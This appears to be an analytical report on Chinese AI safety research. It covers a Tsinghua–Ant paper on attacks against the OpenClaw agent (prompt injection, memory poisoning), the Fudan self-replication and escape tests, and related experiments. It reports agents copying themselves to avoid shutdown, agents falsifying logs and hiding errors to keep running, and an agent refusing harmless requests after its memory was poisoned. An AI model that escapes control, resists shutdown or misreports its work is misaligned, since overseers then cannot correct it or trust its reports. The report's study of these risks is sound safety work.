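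Policy attention does not fit the dates of the group's work very well. *AI Safety in China #20* describes a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 as a strong signal that the top leadership was paying more attention to both development and safety. By then BeaverTails and Safe RLHF were well over a year old, and Ji and colleagues had posted their paper ten months before. The two 2023 works also came before the Communist Party plenum of July 2024 and the first national AI safety framework. These events cannot have drawn Yang's group into the field, though official interest may well keep academics there and attract new ones.

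A simpler explanation for the group's work in 2023 is that it saw a research opportunity. Researchers had already developed ways to keep reinforcement learning within set limits, and Dai and colleagues believed they were the first to combine these with RLHF. ChatGPT had just made language models the most exciting subject in the field. An academic who knew the older methods could see the chance to publish without being prompted by a grant call or a speech by Xi Jinping.

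### What the incentives favour

If these incentives influence academics, they should also affect which safety papers academics write. A benchmark or dataset takes months to build, and other researchers cite it every time they use it. An attack on a well-known model either works or doesn't, and a successful one is easy to publish. Researchers get very little credit for carefully checking someone else's result or spending a year on a defence that fails.

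BeaverTails fits this account. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 of its examples, and in some experiments used the group's reward and cost models in place of human judges, so the group got credit for work it didn't have to do. The slower work on Safe RLHF also fits it, since the proof that a method of this kind converges came two and a half years after the original paper.

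Safe RLHF is less easily explained as career-building. Three rounds of annotation, attacks and retraining are a lot of effort for one conference paper, and the group then released the data and code so that others could check the results. The 2024 paper is even harder to explain this way, because it casts doubt on the kind of training that the group had helped to develop. The Chinese papers that Concordia AI picked out in its newsletter in late 2025 were not mostly about attacks either. They covered safer protein models, a defence against malicious fine-tuning, a way to unlearn harmful data and self-replication risk in AI agents. The editors chose papers they found notable, though, so these are probably better than average.

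The 2024 paper is also an unusual negative result, with a theorem, a memorable analogy with springs and a surprising claim, all of which help with reviewers. The incentive account predicts that academics will avoid dull results, such as a defence that made no difference, but not that they will avoid bad news about alignment. This prediction is difficult to test because a student with a dull result will often move on to another project without publishing it.

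Academic incentives are weakest at the stage where a company might use the work. Yang's group could publish its Safe RLHF paper at ICLR whether or not any developer adopted the method. Testing whether it still works on a model a hundred times larger would require a company's chips and cooperation, and possibly its permission to publish, so many academics would reasonably prefer to start the next paper.

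## Tsinghua University and its company partners

Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, works with AI companies in more ways than Yaodong Yang's group did with Baichuan. Its researchers write papers with company staff, and some of its doctoral students intern at AI developers. The Wire China's *Tsinghua’s Central Role in China’s AI Revolution* (2026) calls it the institution behind Zhipu and "a host of other startups". In July 2026 it also opened a centre for AI safety research, reportedly without government or university money. All this gives companies many chances to take part in safety research, though much of their work with Tsinghua has little to do with safety.

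### The OpenClaw paper with Ant Group

In March 2026, while Chinese agencies were warning about the OpenClaw agent, researchers from Tsinghua and Ant Group published an analysis of how it could go wrong. Ant has an interest in the subject because it runs the payment app Alipay, and a hijacked agent with access to someone's account could spend their money.

OpenClaw takes instructions through chat apps and can run commands and change files on the user's computer. It remembers earlier sessions, and users can add plugins called "skills", many of them written by strangers. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the program's operation into five stages and proposes a layer of defence for each.

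| Stage | Layer | Example of a threat | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation: the agent loads its settings and skills | Foundational base | A malicious skill takes the place of a legitimate one | Analyse each skill's code and check its digital signature before loading it |
| Input: it reads messages, files and web pages | Input perception | A web page contains hidden instructions | Rank the developer's instructions above outside text, and use a small model to flag text that gives orders |
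| Inference: it reasons and consults its memory | Cognitive state | An attacker plants a false rule in the memory | Check new memories before saving them, and keep trusted copies to restore |
| Decision: it chooses tools and makes a plan | Decision alignment | The plan drifts away from the user's request | Have a second model compare the plan with the request |
| Execution: it carries out the plan | Execution control | Harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful program | Restrict what the agent can do on the computer, and ask a human before irreversible actions |

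The researchers demonstrated one failure at each stage. For the memory stage, they planted an invented policy, and the agent kept refusing a harmless request in later sessions. The failure at the decision stage needed no attacker. A user asked for a basic security check, and the agent took steps that each looked reasonable by themselves, including changing the firewall and restarting services, until nobody could reach the system.

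That case is the closest the paper comes to alignment, and most of the rest is computer security. Deng and colleagues assume the language model inside the agent is trustworthy and leave out attacks on its parameters. The framework is therefore not designed for a model that someone corrupted during training, though the decision layer might catch some of the model's plans.

Deng and colleagues' main criticism of existing defences is that each guards a single point, while an attack can develop over several stages. Hidden text on a web page might corrupt the agent's memory today and cause an unauthorised action next week. They want several layers of defence so that no single failure is fatal. However, for ten of the 15 types of threat in their own table, including prompt injection, only one layer offers any protection. The execution layer could still limit the damage from a successful injection,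 for example by stopping the agent from sending files to a stranger. But the ticks in the table are design goals, not test results, so we don't yet know how well the layers would work together.

Ten of the 18 authors list only Tsinghua as their affiliation, seven list only Ant, and the first author, Xinhao Deng, lists both. The last three authors, including the corresponding author, Qi Li, are all at Tsinghua, so Concordia AI's anchor rule would count this as purely a Tsinghua paper. Fractional counting would credit Ant with about 42 per cent of it.

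The author list does not show who did which part, but the project probably grew out of existing work at the university. A month earlier, Deng, Li, three of the other Tsinghua authors and one more colleague had released a paper on hijacking agents automatically.

Concordia AI lists the framework among the technical responses to OpenClaw. It also lists work by researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University, who disclosed a vulnerability together with a patch. OpenClaw users could apply the patch immediately, but most of the framework still has to be built.

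### The DeepSeek paper on reward models

DeepSeek played a larger part in its joint paper with Tsinghua. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are easier to get right when a simple rule can determine the correct answer, as in much of mathematics, than when questions are open-ended. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve reward models on open-ended questions by letting them use more computing power for each judgement.

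Their reward model is itself a language model. It reads a question and some candidate answers, and writes down principles for judging that particular question. It then criticises the answers in the light of those principles and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Chance plays some part in what a language model writes, so asking again produces different principles and slightly different scores. The system asks k times and adds up the scores:

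final score of an answer = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ

If answer A gets 7, 8 and 6 and answer B gets 7, 6 and 7, the first judgement is a tie, but A wins on the total, 21 to 20. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to estimate which judgements are sound. In their main results, the system kept only the better half.

The reward model learned partly by trial and error. When it had several answers to compare, it received +1 for giving the highest score to the answer marked best in the training data, and −1 otherwise. The full version averaged 69.9 on a set of standard tests for reward models, compared with 67.5 for a version that did not write principles.

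Both figures are for a single judgement per question. With 32 judgements the average rose to 71.0, and with the second model as a filter it reached 72.8, a little above the 71.3 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers built their model from Gemma-2-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. On one of the tests, 32 judgements from their model did about as well as a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model.

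Extra judgements remove random errors well but do little about a shared bias. If the model's principles all favour long answers, 32 judgements will all contain the same mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that toxic training data could lead the model to write principles that amplify biases.

It is reasonable to call this safety research. Developers align their models largely with reward models, so a better reward model should produce a model that does more of what people want. Liu and colleagues also write in their ethics statement that such methods can help to "scale human oversight". Scaling oversight is a problem in alignment because people cannot check everything a capable model writes.

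The argument against counting the DeepSeek paper as safety research is that a company with no interest in safety would still want it. The tests measure how often the judge picks the better answer, not whether a model in training could learn to fool it. The second question matters more for safety, and Alibaba's paper on reward hacking addressed it directly. The DeepSeek paper is alignment research in the broad sense, which includes most work on getting models to follow instructions. Counting it as frontier safety research would make DeepSeek look more concerned about severe risks than the paper warrants.

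Five of the eight authors, including the last author, Yu Wu, list only DeepSeek as their affiliation, and two list only Tsinghua. The first author, Zijun Liu, lists both and did the work during an internship at DeepSeek. DeepSeek presumably also supplied the chips.

### Spin-offs and professors' shares

Zhipu grew out of Tang Jie's research group at Tsinghua, which ties the company to the university much more closely than a joint paper could. Chinese law encourages such companies. Under a 2015 revision of the law on commercialising research, a state university that sells or licenses a discovery must pay at least half of the net income to the people who contributed most to it. If the university exchanges the discovery for shares in a company, it must give them at least half of those shares. University presidents can generally take such rewards in cash but not in shares.

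A professor who owns part of a company has a financial reason to prefer research topics that help the company sell its products. RealAI is a security firm, so research demonstrating frightening attacks is good for its business. Its joint paper with Tsinghua on doctored images is therefore also good publicity, though the paper may be entirely sound and the researchers might well have written it anyway.

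A professor who owns shares in a developer has the opposite incentive. Zhipu has released open-weight models, so its shareholders would be unlikely to welcome a finding like Ji and colleagues', that a little retraining can undo a model's safety training. A professor with such shares might be more comfortable working on better rewards for coding agents, which improves the product and still counts as alignment.

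Even without any dishonesty, a slight preference for convenient problems could change what a group publishes over several years, because alignment has more good problems than any group can work on. This worry is plausible but untested. Someone with access to a database of safety papers could test it by comparing a group's topics before and after its professor founded a company.

Founding a company also has an advantage for safety research. A professor who helps run an AI developer can at least ask for the chips to test an idea on a large model, and may be able to get a successful method into the developer's next model without having to interest another company in it.

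### Company grants and joint laboratories

Companies pay for university research through joint laboratories and grants. Some, including Tencent and Ant, also run open funds with the China Computer Federation, China's main professional society for computer scientists. Academics apply to these funds with proposals on topics that interest the companies.

Companies' announced priorities are mostly commercial. *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* (Packer and Huang, 2025) reports that research arms of Alibaba and Tencent had increased their funding for university AI projects, with an emphasis on language processing, computer vision and cloud computing, and that Huawei was working with several elite universities on AI chips. Safety is not among these priorities, though a project on jailbreaks could easily be funded as language processing research.

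An outsider can learn more from a grant's terms than from its size. A company that chooses the topic, owns the results and can delay publication is more or less hiring a cheap contractor. Money that a professor can spend on any student and any question is closer to a donation. Safety researchers need this second kind of funding more than researchers in most fields do, because their most useful results are often unwelcome to the company that pays.

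Companies also have political reasons to fund universities. Rogier Creemers, who lectures on modern China at Leiden University, told Packer and Huang that the government expects companies to support its development goals. If it asks them to help keep universities healthy, he said, they had better do so. He thinks the threat of another crackdown on technology companies strongly encourages them to comply. If he is right, a joint laboratory is weak evidence that the company is interested in its research.

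Recruitment is probably a stronger motive. Ruibin Bai, a professor at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, says that private companies pay more than universities and offer better careers, although layoffs recently sent some people back to academia. Alibaba and Tencent have worked with universities on courses and internships as well as research, which helps them identify the best students early. Zijun Liu did several months of work for DeepSeek while still at Tsinghua. Companies that recruit this way will mostly support students with the skills they plan to hire, so developers have little reason to fund safety students while they have few safety jobs to fill.

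Academics also help companies develop products directly. According to Packer and Huang, researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University and Zhejiang University helped DeepSeek refine its language models and training data. A company's close ties to a university may therefore have little to do with safety.

### The safety hub at the College of AI

Tsinghua's new centre, the 清智人工智能安全枢纽 (roughly, the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub), is the clearest sign of the university's interest in severe risks. It opened at the College of AI a couple of days before the Shanghai conference in July 2026, alongside an international academic symposium. The university announced it on 21 July.

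Nathan Labenz, who attended, reported for Cognitive Revolution that the hub has five founding board members, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua to help lead it. Several speakers said they wanted it to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers can come to work for a time and exchange ideas. They had counted about 16 such hubs around the world. The hub plans to bring foreign researchers to Beijing and pay for Tsinghua students to spend time at hubs abroad.

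The research presented at the opening was also closer to frontier risk than the papers with Ant and DeepSeek. Presenters cited Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which all test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, had already helped to start the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Yao, who is dean of the College of AI, signed the declaration from the group's 2026 London meeting, which dealt with the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

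It is less clear who funds the hub. Labenz recalls being told that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and he guesses that it was philanthropic. If so, the hub is a welcome exception, because private donors in China give so little to safety research. But what he heard is equally consistent with a gift from a technology company or its founder. Such a gift would matter because the hub's researchers may one day want to test that company's models and publish the results. The hub could easily address suspicions of a conflict of interest by naming its donors.

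The exchanges might help students with the shortage of safety jobs after a PhD, though only for a few months at a time. Students would also meet possible employers, many of them abroad, so the hub could train people for jobs in Berkeley and London as well as Beijing. It would need to offer longer posts to keep them.

### What a company's name on a paper is worth

Joint papers are the easiest of these links for outsiders to see, but they are limited evidence of how seriously a company takes safety. Seven people at Ant, or eight counting Deng, put their names to a study of agent security, and the company presumably allowed them to publish it. Ant can hardly claim not to know that a web page can hijack an agent, and it employs people who would know what to do about it.

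However, a company loses very little by publishing the flaws of someone else's product, and neither Ant nor Tsinghua makes OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues did report that DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, was a worse judge of answers than a smaller model on a 300-question sample. They deserve credit for including this result, but it is unlikely to have driven customers away from DeepSeek.

Some joint papers deal with more serious failures. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, lists a paper by Tsinghua, Tencent and others on safety risks that arise during a model's training. It also describes a paper by China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. For the second paper, researchers gave ten leading models tasks that an agent could complete only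 by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, and better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour.

A company planning to sell agents ought to worry about a result like this. But the paper does not oblige China Mobile to do anything, and in a company that large, the paper's authors may never have met the people who decide what to sell.

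The company would show stronger commitment by risking money or its reputation. It could let academics test a model before release and publish whatever they find, or delay a launch because of their results. An easier step for Ant would be to disclose which of the five layers it uses to protect its own agents.

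## Fudan University's self-replication tests and the shortage of compute

One of the most widely reported Chinese safety results came from a university rather than a company. In December 2024 four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two freely available language models could copy themselves and set the copy running. They did their main experiments on a single machine with eight chips. The work shows what a university can find out with little compute, meaning the processing power needed to train, run and test models. It also helps to show which questions a university doesn't have enough compute to study.

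Self-replication worries safety researchers because switching off a dangerous AI system achieves little if another copy is running elsewhere. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the Fudan University group's project page, quotes a statement on "red lines" by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and others. The statement says that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

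### The first test

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A language model only writes text, so the researchers connected each one to a program that ran its commands on a computer and sent back the results. The program also made the model list what it did not yet know and plan three steps ahead. To succeed, the combined system (the agent) had to create, without human help, a second agent that worked the same way and kept running independently of the first.

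The researchers told each agent to replicate itself and then did not intervene. Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five. Neither ever refused, and Pan and colleagues suspect that the developers had not trained them to. In one failed trial, the agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model. In others, Llama started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model.

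With only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent for Qwen and from 19 to 81 per cent for Llama, so Qwen's higher success rate may be due to chance. This matters little for the main claim, since a single success shows that self-replication is possible. A bigger limitation is that the copy ran on the same machine as the original in these trials. The group had earlier seen an agent copy itself between two machines on a local network, but the success rates do not cover that.

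### Thirty-two models

The group's larger study came three months later. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models, ranging from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, ten trials each. This time the agent had to copy itself into a separate virtual machine, though still on the same physical server. It had to log in, transfer its files, start the model and then start the program around it. The researchers left some necessary software off the installation list to see whether the agent would notice.

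Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once. Mistral's largest model and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 each succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in 30 per cent. The paper needed more careful editing, since in some places it gives the number of successful systems as nine, but nine would support the argument just as well.

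Models with higher average scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, generally succeeded in copying themselves more often. The correlation between score and success rate was 0.69, and no model with an average below 39 succeeded. This suggests that the ability to self-replicate comes with ordinary skill at using a computer, which developers are trying hard to improve.

Pan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B in harder scenarios. When the target machine was short of disk space, the agent deleted existing files. In the most alarming case, the researchers asked it to read a file about a system upgrade and keep the system running. The file mentioned that the old version would shut down permanently, and the agent copied itself to another server without being told to.

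This is also the weakest evidence in the paper. The reason given in the file for the upgrade was the old system's "self-replication risk", wording that came close to suggesting self-replication. The researchers describe a successful run but do not report how many runs they made.

### What the agents were given

The main objection to both studies is that the researchers gave the agents nearly everything they needed, leaving a task that would be routine for a junior system administrator. Each agent had a command line, its own weights (the trained parameters) in a folder, and scripts for starting the model. In the second study, the instructions also included login details for the target machine. Nobody was guarding the weights or watching the network.

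Escaping from a company would be much harder, because a model would have to get its weights past the company's security, find somewhere to run and avoid detection for long enough to matter. METR, an American testing organisation, has described a scenario in which an agent earns or steals money, buys computing power and installs itself on it. The first Fudan paper left testing such scenarios to later work.

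In the 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities, and that they set out to measure replication. They add that people already give agents access to other machines, for example to help manage servers, and that an agent might find a password in a file. Finally, an agent with no tendency to escape could still copy itself if a criminal told it to.

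These are good reasons to run the test, but they don't quite justify the title of the first paper. The red-line statement is about copying without human approval, but in the main trials a human had asked for the copy. Pan and colleagues could answer that the statement covers what a system is *able* to do, and an agent that can copy itself on request can presumably do it unasked. But the tests don't measure how likely an agent is to try, or how far it would get against a competent security team.

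Their comparison with American developers is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that stronger models failed at parts of self-replication, and the Fudan group attributes this to tests that didn't bring out the models' full ability. That may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differed. One of OpenAI's was to write a server that checked its users through the Bitcoin network, and the Fudan test included nothing similar. The Fudan results are decent evidence that the set-up makes a big difference, but they do not show that Qwen is better at escaping than OpenAI's o1.

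The group makes much bolder claims on its project page. It presents the work as the solution to an 80-year-old problem, with possible benefits for planetary exploration, and as evidence of a possible threat to human existence. The page also lists coverage in *Forbes* and *The Independent*. This fits the usual academic incentives, which favour striking results. To its credit, the group published the design of its agent program in detail and criticised the large developers for not doing the same.

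### Later and harder tests

In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to cover every stage of a model's escape, which they divided into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying the model onto new computers and staying there. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks and found that the models could rent cloud computers and extract weights from behind simple security, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but were improving quickly. The institute's later trends report also found fast increases in these abilities, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

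A test of ability can also miss differences in behaviour. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models no instruction to replicate. Two models copied themselves in every trial, but one always made more copies than the job required and the other never did.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, ran a test that included breaking into another computer, a step the Fudan tests had left out. Its agents had to find a security flaw, steal login details, transfer the files and start a working copy. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. In one run, after a single prompt, it spread across computers in four countries in under three hours.

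But Palisade had deliberately built the flaws into the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable. Malware has copied itself for decades, but it is usually tiny, whereas a language model would have to copy its weights too.

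Model size was again the main obstacle in tests Anthropic published in October 2026. The best performer was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu with 744 billion parameters. It spread across all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But it was too large for those machines, so it installed a much smaller Llama model on each. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

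In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies computer worms, says the break-in method was trivial and disputes the term "self-replicating", though he thinks such models are on their way.

The Fudan group's basic finding has therefore held up rather well. Later agents did more of the work themselves, including the break-in. The tests still lack a defender who is trying to stop the agents.

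### Why the models had to be open-weight

An agent can copy itself only if it can access its own weights. Users of GPT or Gemini send text to a company's servers and get text back, so an agent built on one of these models can copy the surrounding program but not the model. If OpenAI switched off its server, the original and the copy would both stop working. Pan and colleagues give this as a reason for using Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

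Palisade had the same problem with GPT and Claude, so it had them install Qwen instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, Antena 3 reports. That is a useful measure of hacking skill, but Claude was copying a different model. Only the developer of a closed or unreleased model has the access needed to run the full test on it.

Academics who do this work therefore depend on which models the companies choose to release. Seventeen of the 32 models in the larger Fudan study came from foreign organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, and 15 from Chinese ones. If Alibaba stopped releasing its larger models, Chinese safety researchers and Palisade would lose some of the best models they can test.

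### How much memory a model needs

Free weights are not much use without enough chips to hold them. Developers commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 144 GB of memory:

72 billion × 2 bytes = 144 GB

Training takes much more memory. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter of an existing model, needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter with a common method. Two bytes store the parameter, two store the gradient (the direction in which to change it), four store a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight store two running averages of past gradients.

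72 billion × 16 bytes = 1,152 GB, or about 1.15 TB

The table converts these amounts into chips with 80 GB of memory each, rounded up to whole chips.

| Model size | Memory to load | Chips | Memory for full fine-tuning | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 112 GB | 2 |
| 72 billion | 144 GB | 2 | 1.15 TB | 15 |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1.49 TB | 19 | 11.9 TB | 149 |

These are minimum figures, because the text the model is processing also takes up memory. A group with one eight-chip server can run and fully fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. It can run a 72-billion-parameter model but not fully fine-tune it, and it can't load GLM-5.2 at 2 bytes per parameter.

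Researchers short of compute can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which brings the 72-billion-parameter model down to 36 GB. The Fudan group did this in its first runs, on two machines with mid-range chips, and probably did so again in 2025, since the target machine had only one 80 GB chip. For training, researchers can leave the original parameters unchanged and adjust a small set of added ones. This takes much less compute, but it may not show how full retraining would affect a model's safety.

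### How much compute Chinese universities have

Researchers' papers give some idea of the hardware university groups can use. The larger Fudan study ran on a server with eight Nvidia A800 chips. Each trial was limited to two hours for the 12 models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the other 20. If every trial had run to its limit, the server would have needed about 373 hours, or 16 days, to finish them all. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $6,000, less than the 70 annotators who worked on Safe RLHF together earned in two days.

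Baichuan's cluster of 1,024 chips of the same type would have needed about three hours to supply as much computing time as all the Fudan trials used.

A group may have access to more chips than it reports using, however. The choice of models is better evidence of a shortage. The Fudan list includes two smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, its main reasoning model at the time, but not R1 itself. R1 was also open-weight, and a more obvious candidate for a study of frontier risk. But it has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it would have needed nine 80 GB chips, and the server had eight. The researchers do not give this as their reason, but they probably could not have run R1 on that server without heavy compression. Ji and colleagues at Peking University did say that cost had stopped them from following a model through its whole training.

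American export controls presumably make the shortage worse. After Washington restricted the A100 in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 for China, and Washington restricted that chip too a year later. The A800 has as much memory as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The slower exchange mainly hampers large training runs, in which many chips work together, and matters much less for tests like Fudan's. The controls may also affect universities indirectly. Companies can usually outbid a professor for whatever chips are available, yet the people who complained to Graylin about a lack of chips for safety tests worked in or around companies.

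Several Chinese cities offer vouchers that pay part of the cost of rented computing. A voucher could easily cover an experiment like Fudan's, but it is unlikely to pay for several months on a cluster the size of Baichuan's. Hardware lists and prices are only indirect evidence. A survey of how many chips Chinese safety researchers can use, and for how long, would be much better.

### Which questions this rules out

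The most important work that the shortage of compute prevents is research on pre-training at full scale. A university group cannot track a frontier model during training to see when a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive first appears, or repeat the run with different data to find the cause.

In both papers, the Fudan group proposes removing material about language models and agents from the training data, so that a model never learns how to copy itself. To test this properly, researchers would have to train one model with the material and another without it. A very small model wouldn't work for this test, because it would fail to replicate either way. The smallest models that succeeded in the study had about 14 billion parameters.

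The cost of such a run is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Pan and colleagues report that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on as much text would need:

6 × 14 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ calculations

An A800 can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second, and it is reasonable to assume 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, each run would take about 48 years on Fudan's eight chips or about four and a half months on Baichuan's cluster, and the experiment requires two runs. A shorter run would use less compute, but the resulting model might be too weak to replicate itself.

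Universities can still do a good deal of safety research with limited compute. The Fudan papers also suggest training models to refuse instructions to replicate, and editing existing models so that they no longer do it. Full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 224 GB of memory, or three chips, so a university could test both ideas on a model known to be able to copy itself. It could then check whether the refusals survive the kind of retraining that Ji and colleagues used to undo safety training. Universities can also study attacks, agent testing, unlearning and interpretability on small and medium-sized models, which probably helps to explain why so many Chinese safety papers are about these topics.

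Academics outside China face many of the same limits, although export controls do not stop a Canadian university from buying the newest chips. A University of Toronto group that built a prototype AI worm in 2026 also used a model that anyone can download, Scientific American reported. Its leader, Nicolas Papernot, complained in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that academics learn about security incidents only what AI developers choose to release. He said they therefore have to spend a lot of time working out what the threat is before they can start on a defence.

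## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and evaluations

The Shanghai AI Laboratory can run experiments too large for a university group with one server. It trains its own models and tests those of other developers. In July 2025 it released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, to help developers decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The framework sets out what to do at each level of risk but leaves a lot of room for judgement about which level a model has reached. Companies don't have to follow it, although the developer Zhipu has helped adapt it for open-weight models.

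### Between a university and a company

The laboratory began as part of Shanghai's industrial policy. Gong Zheng, then the city's acting mayor, unveiled it at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2020, during a ceremony for investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*. The laboratory describes itself as "a national-level new-type research institute" in China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*.

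Shanghai AI Laboratory has close ties to universities. *PJLab*, an entry in the anonymous online directory LabIndex, lists its founding partners as Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan and the AI company SenseTime. The laboratory has also launched a joint institute with the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). According to CUHK, the laboratory's representative at the time described a strategy of working with top universities and building a network of centres in Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities.

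LabIndex estimates the laboratory's budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan a year and its computing cluster at more than 30,000 AI chips, but gives no sources, so both figures could be badly wrong. Even a tenth of that many chips would be about three times as many as in Baichuan's cluster and several hundred times as many as the eight in Fudan's server.

Retraining a large model to test whether its safeguards still work afterwards takes a large cluster. The biggest open-weight model in the laboratory's 2026 evaluations, Moonshot's Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, it needs at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to load. A university could send questions to such a model over the internet but could not retrain it. The laboratory also has more people for this work. Its 2026 evaluation report has 21 authors, compared with four for Fudan's first self-replication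 paper.

The strongest Chinese models now come from companies. The *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a Berlin think tank, calls state-backed laboratories like this one frontrunners in advanced AI development, which is hard to defend. A laboratory can still be a good tester without the best model, but it needs people who know how to train a large model, enough chips and some freedom to publish bad news about other people's products. This laboratory has the people and very probably the chips. Its freedom to publish is more doubtful, because the city that supports it also wants Chinese AI companies to succeed.

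### The 45-degree principle

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, introduced what he calls the "45-degree law" at the 2024 Shanghai conference. A developer whose models become safer as fast as they become more capable would follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper from the laboratory and Tsinghua, proposes the law as a guide to developing trustworthy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have.

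According to a later paper, *R²AI* (2025), it is tolerable for a developer to fall below the line briefly, but staying there for long makes catastrophic misalignment more likely. Going above the line may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

Zhou's rule is clear as a complaint that the industry spends too little on safety. In his 2024 speech, he called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety research, according to MERICS. But it has a basic problem as a rule for developers, because an angle on a graph depends on the units, and safety and capability have no common unit.

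Suppose a new model scores 60 on a test of general ability, where the old one scored 40. It refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, up from 90. Safety has risen by 5 points and capability by 20:

angle = arctan(5 / 20) ≈ 14°

By this measure the developer is far below the line. But the share of harmful requests that succeed has halved, from 10 to 5 per cent, so an attacker now needs 20 attempts on average to get one harmful answer, where 10 used to be enough. Measured that way, safety has risen by 100 per cent, while capability has risen by 50 per cent:

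angle = arctan(100 / 50) ≈ 63°

The same model now appears to be well above the line, and its developer could argue that it has been too cautious.

The principle also does not specify where the line starts or how long a "temporary" dip may last. A developer that starts well below the line could improve both qualities equally for years and stay just as far below it. Proportional progress may be the wrong target for the worst dangers. If a model becomes able to help someone make a pathogen, its safeguards against that have to be extremely reliable, however well it handles other requests on average.

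The laboratory's position paper defines five levels of trustworthiness, which concern perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In 2025 Zhou proposed a scale from L1 to L5 that links levels of capability to safety standards. Concordia AI reports that, on this scale, an L4 system can outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities". Developers would still have to work out how to test for these capabilities.

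The 45-degree principle's vagueness has probably helped it politically, because officials can endorse it without asking anyone to slow down. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's national planning agency, praised it at the 2025 conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang called for more agreement on how to balance development and safety.

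In 2024 Zhou also suggested warning lines and red lines, a more demanding idea that the framework develops. A model that crosses a red line counts as too dangerous, however well its developer has done on safety in general.

### From risk areas to zones

Version 1.0 of the framework covers seven areas of risk:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development, in which AI systems develop AI without adequate human control
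- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

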